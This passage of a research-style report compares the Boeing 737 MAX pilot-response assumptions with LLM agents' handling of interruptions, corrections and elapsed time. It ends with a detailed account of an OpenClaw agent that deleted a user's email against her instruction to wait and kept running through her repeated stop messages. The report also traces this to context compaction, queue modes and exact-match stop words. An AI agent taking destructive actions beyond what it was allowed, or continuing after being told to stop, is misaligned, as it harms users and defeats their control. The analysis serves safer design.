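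"Immediately" meant within about four seconds. BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet* traced the figure to FAA guidance, which allowed pilots one second to recognise an emergency and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification, found no studies to support these times.

The figure fed into a simple calculation. As Bellamy (2019) explained, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

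$$0.27 \times 4 = 1.08 \text{ degrees},$$

which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. BNN Bloomberg reported that Boeing and the FAA had considered pilots' reactions only at a slower rate of 0.20 degrees a second, which gives 0.8 degrees. On the flights that crashed, the first movements lasted nine or ten seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, that is about two and a half degrees, more than twice what the calculation allowed for.

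Boeing had early evidence that four seconds might be too short. According to the House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020), one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quoted a November 2012 email in which a Boeing employee wrote that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether to raise the risk rating. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing did not tell the FAA about these trials.

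In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Aviation Week reported that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the updated software, while the NTSB reported that pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. Boeing imitated an MCAS failure in the simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings, so even a careful repeat of the test would have missed their effect.

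The crews had to deal with those warnings first. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, a stall warning began shaking the control column as the aircraft left the ground, and other alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, suggest that fear and noise reduced the crew's ability to reason. The first officer had trouble finding the right checklist. Retracting the flaps armed MCAS, which neither pilot knew existed.

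The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the switches on his control wheel without mentioning it in the recorded conversation. He then handed control to the first officer, who may not have known about these corrections. The first officer did not fully counter MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Even a pilot who suspected the trim could have been misled. Barshi and colleagues explain that if the autopilot trims the nose down by mistake, pulling back on the column normally stops the trim motor. MCAS disabled that protection, so pulling back did not stop the motor. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether pulling would help. Barshi and colleagues class this as a form of mode error.

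The FAA had revised the emergency procedure after the first accident, before the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently moved the switches that cut off the electric trim, as the revised procedure required. But the nose was still trimmed down, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight data suggest that, about half a minute before impact, they had turned the electric trim back on. They used it briefly to raise the nose, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

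A different Lion Air crew had survived the same sensor fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After MCAS had activated several times, the captain cut off the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it off for good. This crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. In the notation introduced earlier, E contains pilots who recognise one clear fault and correct it at once, so all three real crews fell outside it.

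The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking into account every alert that could accompany the failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed.
- Require the same of manufacturers for all other large aircraft certified in the United States.
- Notify foreign regulators so that they could consider doing likewise.
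- Develop sound methods, with human-factors experts, for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
- Write those methods into its rules and re-examine the assumptions that its guidance already allowed.
- Develop design standards for tools that help pilots see which of several alerts to deal with first.
- Require aircraft to have such tools.

These recommendations call for the manufacturer to test under realistic conditions whether pilots respond as assumed. The NTSB asked for more than an increase in the assumed four-second response time. A crew that takes ten seconds to respond to one alert may take much longer with five, or deal with the wrong one. Sumwalt stressed in an NTSB statement that the report did not judge the pilots' actions, and he left that judgment to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

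### Do labels such as "complacency" explain anything?

The NTSB attributed the Asiana crew's poor monitoring partly to "automation reliance". Dekker and Hollnagel objected to explanations of this kind in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). Suppose an investigator says a crew missed a falling airspeed because they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it, the explanation is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel argued that terms like "complacency" replace one broad label with another instead of breaking behaviour into parts that researchers can study. Explanations that use these terms are also hard to disprove, because an investigator can apply them to almost any failure afterwards.

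Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, defending the three concepts in the title as scientific constructs supported by a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. For example, someone may have little idea what a system is doing and still perform well until something unexpected happens.

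The reply is convincing for experiments in which researchers measure the state separately from the error. For example, they can record how often people look at an instrument before it fails, then test whether those who looked less were slower to notice. Accident investigators often can't do this, so the objection is stronger there. Sarter and Woods attribute many of their pilots' errors to a lack of "mode awareness", which comes close to restating the errors. But they also call situation awareness "just a label" for several mental processes, and their simulator study separated some of these. Some pilots could describe the autothrottle's behaviour correctly but didn't apply that knowledge when they had to abandon a take-off, while others lacked the knowledge.

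The more specific explanation is also more useful to a designer. If the pilot had seen the autothrottle activate automatically and did not know that it would not do so in hold mode, the designer could change the demonstration, the manual or the autothrottle. Saying that the crew relied too much on automation points only to telling crews to rely on it less.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies involved language models, so applying their findings to agents is an inference. But the conditions that Woods and Sarter identified can also occur with agents. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls after one message, its user may have little idea how the harness works, and the screen may show little of what will happen next. Harnesses also have modes, such as whether a new message waits or interrupts and whether the agent asks before editing a file, and some modes change without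 a command. Automatic compaction can have an effect similar to a mode change, because an agent that has lost an early instruction may treat the same request differently.

The lesson from Boeing's simulator test also applies to AI agents. If designers test whether people answer a permission prompt correctly when it is the only thing on their screen, they learn little about what people will do when they are busy and have several agents running.

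Training is a major difference between pilots and most people who use a coding agent or a voice assistant. The pilots in these studies had completed formal courses, so Sarter and Woods could sensibly recommend better ones. Most of these users have never taken such a course and never will. Their gaps in understanding are probably larger, but we can't tell by how much from the pilot percentages, and a remedy that depends on training will reach few of them.

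A second difference is that engineers specify an aircraft's modes as a finite list, with exact conditions for moving from one to another. They can use software to search that list for places where a pilot is likely to go wrong. The same is true of a harness but not of the model inside it, which may respond to "tidy up this folder" by renaming three files on one occasion and deleting them on another. A user surprised by the deletion has not necessarily mistaken the mode, since the mode may not have changed.

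Aircraft designers have to assume something about how fast pilots react, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while its crew works out what is wrong. Agents have an advantage here, since a coding agent, for example, can usually wait as long as necessary before it deletes a file.

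## How do language-model agents come to depend on turn order and timing?

When a coding agent waits overnight for permission to delete a file, the model's input may contain nothing to show that time has passed before the answer arrives. Models receive a conversation as a series of messages, and developers mostly train and test them on conversations in which people take turns and nothing changes while the model works. Direct evidence supports some of the links between these practices and agents' behavior, while others are inferred.

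### A format with turns but no clock

Developers send conversations to a model in a fixed format. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its Claude models, states that the models are "trained to operate on alternating user and assistant conversational turns". If a developer sends two user messages in a row, Anthropic's software merges them into one turn. Tool results also go back to the model inside a user message. This probably helps explain why so many harnesses deliver corrections when a tool call ends, since the format already calls for a user message at that point.

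In the chat format, a user's message can follow the model's but cannot overlap it, whereas speech can overlap. Each message has content and a role, which identifies the speaker, but no field for the time. The model can therefore determine when the user sent a message only if somebody writes the time into the text or gives the model access to a clock. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time".

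Anthropic's page is direct evidence that the format alternates and that the company trains its models on alternating turns. This training may make models worse at handling a message that breaks the pattern, but that is an inference. Testing it would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on conversations full of interruptions, and none of the studies below does this. Several of them do show that models handle such messages badly, and that extra training can help with a related problem, the passage of time.

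### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard tests that usually keep the problem fixed until the model answers. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, call this the "frozen world" assumption and test models without it on maths and programming problems. One model took more than six minutes on average for the programming problems, long enough for a user to think of something to add.

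The researchers first let a model solve each problem without interruption and measured how much reasoning it wrote. Then they cut the reasoning off at a chosen point between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption, and let the model continue.

Some interruptions were instructions to stop reasoning and answer at once. Accuracy was generally higher when these came later. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, some answers were up to ten times their normal length because the model continued reasoning inside the answer, so a user who needed an immediate answer would still have had to wait. In programming tasks, the model put this reasoning in code comments.

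Other interruptions were instructions to hurry up. These did little damage on easy problems, but on harder ones models sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

The third kind of interruption corrected a detail of the problem, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In one example, a jury scores bands from 0 to a maximum, and the correction changes the lowest score to 1. The model's reasoning repeated the correction, returned to the original wording, identified the conflict and went back and forth between the two versions. The initial instructions had included a notice that the user might send updates and that the model should use them. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after corrections to this "self-doubt", at least when the interruption came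 30% of the way through.

The researchers partly fixed this by adding a few sentences after the correction, in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of maths questions and reduced it on harder maths and on programming, where one of the models, Qwen3, remained fragile. But the researchers wrote those sentences, and the model had not verified anything. An agent benefits from some suspicion of text that appears partway through a task, because the text may come from a web page rather than the user. The fix is therefore safe only if the harness can reliably identify who sent the message.

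Models were also less accurate when the researchers delivered the correction as a new user message than when they placed it inside the model's reasoning. Qwen3, which allows only one block of reasoning per reply, often failed to open and close that block correctly after the interruption. This is some of the best evidence that the chat format itself makes interruptions harder for models to handle, though the difference in accuracy was small.

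Wu and colleagues could run the full test only on models whose weights are public, because companies such as OpenAI don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. They also tested models on single problems, not as agents with tools, and they left it to future work to train models to cope with interruptions.

### Changing a request halfway through a web task

An agent that uses websites changes them as it works, so a new instruction may require it to undo earlier steps. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-sharing site, an online shop, the shop's back office and a map.

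The researchers used a model to rewrite each task as an opening request and a later message, and checked the results by hand. The later message supplies a missing detail (an *addition*), corrects a wrong one (a *revision*), or removes a condition the user no longer wants (a *retraction*). Together, the request and the message mean the same as the original task, so the benchmark can reuse the original answers.

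To decide when to interrupt, the researchers first let the agent work on the opening request without interruption and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the uninterrupted attempt took 20 actions, the message arrived after the twelfth.

They report the results as a curve, which gives the success rate S for each number of actions k that the agent may take after the message:

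$$S(k) = \frac{\text{tasks completed within } k \text{ actions of the message}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Suppose the agent completes the first of four tasks 3 actions after the message, the second after 8 and the third after 20, but never completes the fourth. Then S(5) is 25%, S(10) is 50% and S(30) is 75%.

For all six models, the curves rose steeply for about ten actions and then flattened, so an agent that had not adapted by then usually never did. With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after ten actions and 55% after 30. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks each model completed with the added message, and how many it completed when the researchers withheld the message but still scored the model on the full request.

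| Model | Completed with the message | Completed without it | Completed only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 22 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 44 | 14 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 14 | 5 |

The agents clearly used the messages, and an interruption rarely ruined a task that would otherwise have succeeded. But even the best model failed on 74 of the 165 tasks. The comparison doesn't show how many of these failures the interruption caused, because the agents in the comparison group never got the missing detail. An agent that had the whole request from the start might have failed on many of the same tasks. Some agents also succeeded without the messages, as the third column shows, so not all the messages were as essential as Zou and colleagues intended.

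With revisions, agents that did not get the message almost always failed, because they were working towards the wrong goal. Opus 4.5's success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions of receiving the message. With retractions, agents often succeeded without the message, which mainly helped them finish sooner.

An agent can reply as though it has understood a correction while the software it is using still holds the old instruction. For example, a user asks an agent to compare the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent has entered the starting point and requested a route, the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland, elsewhere in the city. In the failed attempt, the agent may acknowledge the change but leave the old address in the "From" box and report times for the wrong trip. In the successful attempt, it edits the box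 and recalculates the route.

In another test, the researchers split the tasks so that the agent needed up to three messages of different kinds. After the third message, Opus 4.5 had all the information it needed but succeeded on only 42% of tasks, compared with 55% after a single addition. The two tests used different messages, so this only weakly suggests that several corrections are harder to handle than one.

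InterruptBench measures whether the agent completes the task, not whether it does harm, so an agent that reports the wrong travel time gets the same score as one that deletes a customer's record. None of its three kinds of message is an instruction to stop, since a retraction removes a condition but leaves the task in place.

The messages also arrive complete and between two actions, whereas real ones may arrive while a tool is running, and spoken ones are even less orderly. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests adding a phrase such as "no need to restart" to corrections typed while Claude Code is working, because otherwise the agent may discard completed work. This advice is a user protocol about wording that someone who has not read the handbook is unlikely to guess.

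The six models in InterruptBench are now old, and Anthropic has deprecated both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Researchers have begun to test agents in settings that change while the agent works, but these newer benchmarks use other tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. *Words to World* (2026) includes a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent reasons. Claude Code running the newer Opus 5 met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with each of two models. Opus 5 did worse in two other harnesses than in Claude Code, so timing depends partly on the software around the model. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice agents while users add, withdraw and reorder requests during tool calls.

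Earlier benchmarks' use of static environments is well documented. This is probably why agents cope badly with change, since developers work to improve the scores they can measure. But that is an inference, because these studies don't trace any product's failure to the tests its developers used.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often discover what they want while explaining it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models cope with this. The study split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and maths, into pieces, then gave the model either the whole instruction at once or one piece per turn.

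In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that has the whole problem can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the problem is split into pieces, the melting comes in the last piece, so a model that answers earlier will say three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

Laban and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models when an instruction was spread over several turns instead of given all at once. It fell even when the instruction came in only two turns. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. The models guessed at missing details, offered complete solutions too early and then relied too heavily on them. The unstated protocol is that users put everything that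 matters in the first message, but someone still working out what they want cannot do that.

A small model played the user in these conversations. It had access to all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn. It stayed on topic, and by the end every conversation contained enough information to solve the task. Laban and colleagues call this set-up idealised and expect real conversations to go worse.

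*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) gives a reason to think the opposite. The simulated users let a model's wrong assumptions pass, whereas a real person might object. When the researchers rewrote the users' input to make their intentions clearer, models recovered much of the lost performance. The two criticisms are compatible, because the simulated users are more thorough than most people in giving information and more passive when something goes wrong. Tests with such users reveal little about how a model copes with people who contradict themselves, leave halfway through or never mention the last piece of information. The published methods show that the simulated users cooperate, but it is again an inference that agents depend on cooperation because developers tested them with such users.

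Newer models still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered the average score by between 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the best score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a high score on an ordinary benchmark does not guarantee that a model will perform well when the user explains things gradually.

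Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's own earlier replies were a cause. They replayed the conversations with every reply except the last replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. On tasks graded simply as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Earlier replies can therefore hurt or help the model's performance, and removing them all is not a reliable fix. Some of the changes may also have come from chance differences between attempts.

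A related problem arises when a person spreads one answer over several messages. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students a planning assistant called PITCH for two weeks. It asked about their plans every morning and their progress every evening, which produced 336 conversations.

One evening, PITCH asked a student how the day had gone and whether they had managed three planned tasks. The student wrote "Perfect". PITCH treated this as the whole answer and asked which task had been the most engaging. The student then wrote "Yes, I started all of them", still answering the first question, but PITCH moved on again and asked about their focus during the day. The student finished answering the first question in the next message, "Hopefully I will finish by this weekend".

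On average, 3% of the students' turns were late replies of this kind. PITCH prompted them by asking several questions at once, and its designers had made it respond to every message immediately. It treated the Enter key as the end of a turn, even though the student was using it to end a line. Abbas and colleagues recommend that agents wait briefly and treat messages sent close together as parts of one answer. Anthropic's chat format, at least, allows this. It would merge the three messages into one turn if the harness held them back for long enough.

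With PITCH, the result was a confusing conversation. An agent with tools could do more damage if it received "delete the old invoices" and started work while the user was still typing "but keep the ones from 2024". This example is hypothetical, but it differs from the PITCH case only in that the agent has a tool that can delete things.

### How agents judge elapsed time

An agent that looked up a flight's price an hour ago should probably check it again before answering a question about it, but it need not recheck the radius of the Earth. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether models make this distinction as people do. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in which the user asks a follow-up question after the agent has already used a tool. The subjects range from archives, where little changes, to stock markets.

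Each conversation comes in three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The gap lengths depend on the subject, because share prices change faster than regulations. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or use a tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly preferred one or the other and dropped the remaining 46%, so the test covers only the easier decisions.

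They scored 18 models with a *normalised alignment rate*:

$$NAR = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction covers cases where people wanted the agent to use a tool. TP is the number where it tried to, and FN is the number where it did not. The second fraction covers cases where people wanted a direct answer. TN is the number where the agent gave one, and FP is the number where it used a tool anyway.

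Suppose people want a fresh check in 10 cases and a direct answer in 20. An agent that checks in 8 of the 10 and answers directly in 10 of the 20 scores

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8}{10} + \frac{10}{20}\right) = 65\%$$

An agent that never checks agrees with people in 20 of the 30 cases, but its rate is only ½(0 + 1) = 50%. An agent that always checks also gets 50%, as does one that decides by coin toss, on average.

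Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. The three versions of a conversation are then identical, so no model could tell a gap of a minute from one of a week. Even when every message carried the date and time, no model exceeded 65%. With timestamps, most models used tools more often, both when people wanted them to and when people did not. The timestamps seem to have made these models more cautious in general without helping them recognize when caution was necessary.

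Models also used tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a rough measure of how old the information is. If so, a user who says little and comes back after a week may get stale facts, while one who sends 20 quick messages triggers needless tool calls.

Reasoning made little difference. The Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to be aware of the time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples considerably helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the other models. Further training worked much better. After several small models were trained to prefer the choices people had made, their scores rose sharply on kinds of conversation not included in the training.

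In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) also got good results from training. In their test, the right action depends on how long ago something happened, such as a user's last activity in a login session. A small model trained with the elapsed time in its prompt chose correctly in 99% of cases. Both studies suggest that training can teach models to use the time, although the tests were narrow and the training closely matched them.

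*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on newer models. In one of its invented cases, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the conversation includes notes about fasting beforehand. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The appointment was a month ago, and the record doesn't show whether the user went.

The agent could consult a clock. Four of the five models wrote out their reasoning, and these four checked the clock in 157 of the 168 conversations in which the user had not mentioned the date. In 116 of 346 answers that these models gave after the appointment, having seen the current date from the clock or elsewhere, the reasoning noted that the appointment had passed, but the answer still told the user to prepare for it.

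The rate of this mistake varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 58 of 87 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 84. The mistake was no less common after a longer absence. When the researchers inserted the clock reading themselves, models treated the appointment as still to come in 18 of 93 answers after one month and in 30 of 93 after four.

The mistake disappeared when the harness compared the dates and told the model that the appointment date had passed. But about half of those answers contained words suggesting that the appointment had taken place, though the search for such words also counted hedged mentions. The conversations were all invented and in Chinese, and other models scored the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use. The results still show that giving an agent a clock is not enough to prevent the mistake,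 and that some current models no longer make it.

### When a "yes" comes too late

Suppose an agent finds a folder of 40 files that nobody has opened for a year and asks the user for permission to delete it. The user answers "yes" eight hours later, after a colleague has saved a signed contract in the folder. The user agreed to delete 40 old files, but the agent deletes 41, including the contract.

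The agent asked, waited and received a clear answer, and the user read the question before replying. But the approval was safe only if nothing relevant changed between the question and the answer. The Therac-25 had a similar race condition, over seconds rather than hours. The user protocol is to answer before the facts change, but users cannot follow it reliably because the prompt on their screen still describes the folder as it was that morning.

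Neither Su and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested approvals, so the risk is an inference from their results. Each step that could prevent the accident has a known weakness. The model may not know that eight hours have passed. Even if it does, it may not check the folder again, since the models in TicToc were poor at deciding when to check. Su and colleagues' results suggest that some models might even notice that the plan was out of date and carry it out anyway. A plain "yes" may be riskier than their open question about the evening, because it refers directly to the old plan and gives the model no new reason to reconsider it.

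When a harness prompts the user for permission, it is often holding a tool call that the model has already requested. Once the user agrees, the harness can run the command without calling the model again, so a better model would not always help.

Siavoshian and colleagues argue that ordinary code should handle simple expiry checks because it is more transparent and reliable than a model. A harness could refuse any approval more than an hour old, for instance. That would have prevented the contract's deletion in this example, but not if the colleague had saved the file 30 seconds after the agent asked and the user had answered within a minute. It would also reject many late approvals that were still valid. A more direct check is to list the files again just before deleting them, compare the list with the one the user saw, and ask again if they differ.

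## Why did telling an OpenClaw agent to stop not stop it?

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she got to the computer it was running on.

Yue explained publicly how the agent lost her instruction to wait, but not why her later messages had no effect. OpenClaw's code and documentation explain most of this second failure.

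### Four messages in three minutes

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave it her real inbox. She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to".

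Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts, including a screenshot of the chat. The agent was running commands that searched the inbox and deleted what they found. A comment in one command read "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing". She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

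Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message to the agent, in which she wrote that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

She posted the screenshots on Monday 23 February, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives as the date of the incident. The exchange probably took place on Sunday evening or earlier, because Goldman's article about it came out on Monday at 2:33 pm Eastern time.

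Reports disagree on how much mail she lost. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database says only that it "attempted to delete emails". IBTimes UK described thousands of messages vanishing, but also said the incident "nearly" erased her correspondence. The posts that Willison reproduced give no number. The agent's command included the word "trash", so she may have been able to recover the messages.

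### How the agent lost the instruction to wait

Yue wrote that her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Every batch of emails the agent looks at adds text to the conversation. A small test inbox might never fill the context window, but a real one easily could, and a summary of many senders and subject lines can leave out one sentence the user typed before them.

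The earlier work may have made this worse. If Tom's Hardware is right, the agent had permission to archive mail in the other accounts, and only this inbox had a rule against acting. A summary that kept the task of clearing out old mail but dropped the exception for this inbox would have made deletion look like what Yue wanted. This is an inference, since nobody has published the summary.

The weeks of success on the test inbox were evidence only about runs too short to need compaction. IBTimes UK quotes Yue as saying she made a "rookie mistake" and became overconfident because the workflow had done well on her "toy inbox". AECL made a similar mistake when it trusted the Therac-25 because of its record of ordinary treatments.

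OpenClaw's documentation at the time described two commands for managing compaction. Users could send "/status" to see how much of the context was in use, or "/compact" to trigger a summary themselves, with optional instructions. A user who knew this could have checked the context before handing over a large inbox. The user protocol was to watch for compaction and repeat any important rule afterward, but Yue's request gave her no reason to think about either.

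The evidence that compaction was the cause is Yue's own diagnosis. She was well placed to make it because she works on AI and had the machine in front of her, but she did not publish logs that would let others check. The agent's apology doesn't settle the cause. It wrote "I violated it" and promised that this would not happen again, but a model that had lost the instruction could have written the same thing as soon as Yue complained. A later compaction could also drop the promise, since it was only part of the conversation.

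Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but it does not explain well why the agent continued. The messages telling it to stop were new and short, and the agent was still issuing commands as they arrived.

### What OpenClaw did with a message sent during a run

OpenClaw allows only one run at a time in each conversation, so it needs a rule for messages that arrive while the agent is working. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), a documentation page dated 3 January, described several such rules, called *queue modes*. The table lists the four main modes and an inference about how each would have handled the message "Do not do that".

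| Queue mode | Rule in January 2026 | Likely effect on Yue's message |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Hold messages until the run ends, then deliver them together. | The model reads it after the deletions, along with her other messages. |
| Followup | Hold messages until the run ends, then deliver them in later turns. | The model reads it after the deletions. |
| Steer | Insert the message after the current tool call and cancel calls that have not started. | The model reads it before choosing its next command, and may obey. |
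| Interrupt | Abort the run and start a new one with the newest message. | The run ends, and the model reads the message at the start of a new one. |

The default on every chat service was collect. A later version of the page, preserved in the derivative project openskynet, lists the same default. So unless Yue had changed the setting, OpenClaw held her messages until the agent finished. It would then have waited for a second with no new messages and given the model everything she had typed, including three orders not to do what the agent had already done.

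The screenshot fits this explanation, since the agent kept issuing new commands while she was writing. In steer mode, the model should have received "Do not do that" between two of those commands, and would have had to disregard it. That is possible, because models sometimes mishandle corrections that arrive partway through a task, but collect mode explains the same behaviour without assuming the model ignored anything.

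Without Yue's settings or logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the model read any of her four messages before she killed the process. Users could set the queue mode for a single conversation, for one chat service or for all services, and Yue has not said which mode was active. Her version of OpenClaw is also unknown.

A user looking at the chat would also have had trouble telling whether the model had received the message. OpenClaw turned on the typing indicator as soon as a message joined the queue, so that the "user experience is unchanged while we wait our turn". Between people, a typing indicator is a sign that the other person is writing back, but OpenClaw's could appear when the model would not receive the message until the run was over. The screenshot doesn't show whether Yue saw an indicator, but anyone who did would have had reason to wait for an answer instead of running to the computer.

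OpenClaw could also produce a notice when a message had waited more than about two seconds, but only if verbose logging was on. The documentation told users to look for these notices in the logs, so they were little help to someone using a phone in another room.

Yue could at least see the agent's commands in the chat. According to OpenClaw's current help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, most tool messages appear only if the user has turned on a more detailed display. If that was also true in February, a user with the default settings might not have learned of the deletions until they were over.

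### The six words that bypassed the queue

Some messages never entered the queue. If a user sent "/stop", OpenClaw aborted the run, discarded the waiting messages and stopped any helper agents the run had started. It did the same for six plain words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt".

The stop word had to be the whole message. OpenClaw's old code, visible in the change that replaced it, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, removed spaces from both ends of a message, converted it to lowercase and looked for an exact match in the list. "STOP OPENCLAW" became "stop openclaw", which was not in the list, so OpenClaw treated it as ordinary conversation. "Stop don't do anything" failed for the same reason, although it begins with one of the six words.

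If Yue's copy of OpenClaw contained this code, "stop" alone should have ended the run. Her last two messages each added other words to it, which would have prevented a match. People often add words when they think nobody has heard them.

The developers had chosen this strictness. One of their tests checked that the program did *not* treat "stop please" as a command to abort. A looser rule could make the program abort by mistake when a user writes "wait for Anna's reply before you book" or "don't stop until the folder is empty". But missing a real request to stop can be much worse than stopping by mistake, because the user may lose an inbox instead of just having to restart a task.

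OpenClaw had documented all six words in its help pages and control panel instructions, though another page mentioned only "/stop". The protocol was unstated in the weakest of the three senses introduced earlier, because the rule was written down but didn't appear in the chat where Yue needed it.

### What release 2026.2.24 changed

The developers soon expanded the list from six entries to 20. The additions included "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything", "please stop" and "stop please", the last of which the old test had ruled out. The new code ignores punctuation at the end of a message. It also converts curly apostrophes, which phones often insert, to straight ones, so that "don’t" matches "don't".

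In the tests that came with this change, "do not do that" still did not stop the agent. The developers added that phrase as a stop command before the release, along with stop words in nine other languages, according to the notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). The update feed dates that version to 25 February at 02:59 UTC, two days after Yue's post (OpenClaw, 2026).

The table follows Yue's four messages through the three versions of the code.

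| Time | Message | Old list | Expanded list | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | No effect | No effect | Aborts the run |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | No effect | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No effect | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |

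"No effect" means that the message does not trigger an abort; OpenClaw still puts it in the queue. With this release, Yue could have ended the run with her first order, at 6:01. The developers very likely had her screenshot in mind. Neither the code change nor the release notes mention her, but all three of her orders are now in the list, including the odd phrase "stop don't do anything".

The release kept the assumption about wording. According to the release notes, it preserves "strict standalone matching", so a stop phrase must still be the entire message. Neither "Stop deleting my emails" nor "please do not do that" is in the current list. Yue's exact words now work because they became famous, but the next user in a panic may choose different ones.

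The list can also shrink. "Wait" was one of the original six stop phrases, but it no longer appears on OpenClaw's help page. Someone who learned the old list may now send "wait" and find that the agent treats it as a comment on the task. A broader design question is whether a system should depend on stop phrases at all or give users a separate control.

### Why a running command can still finish

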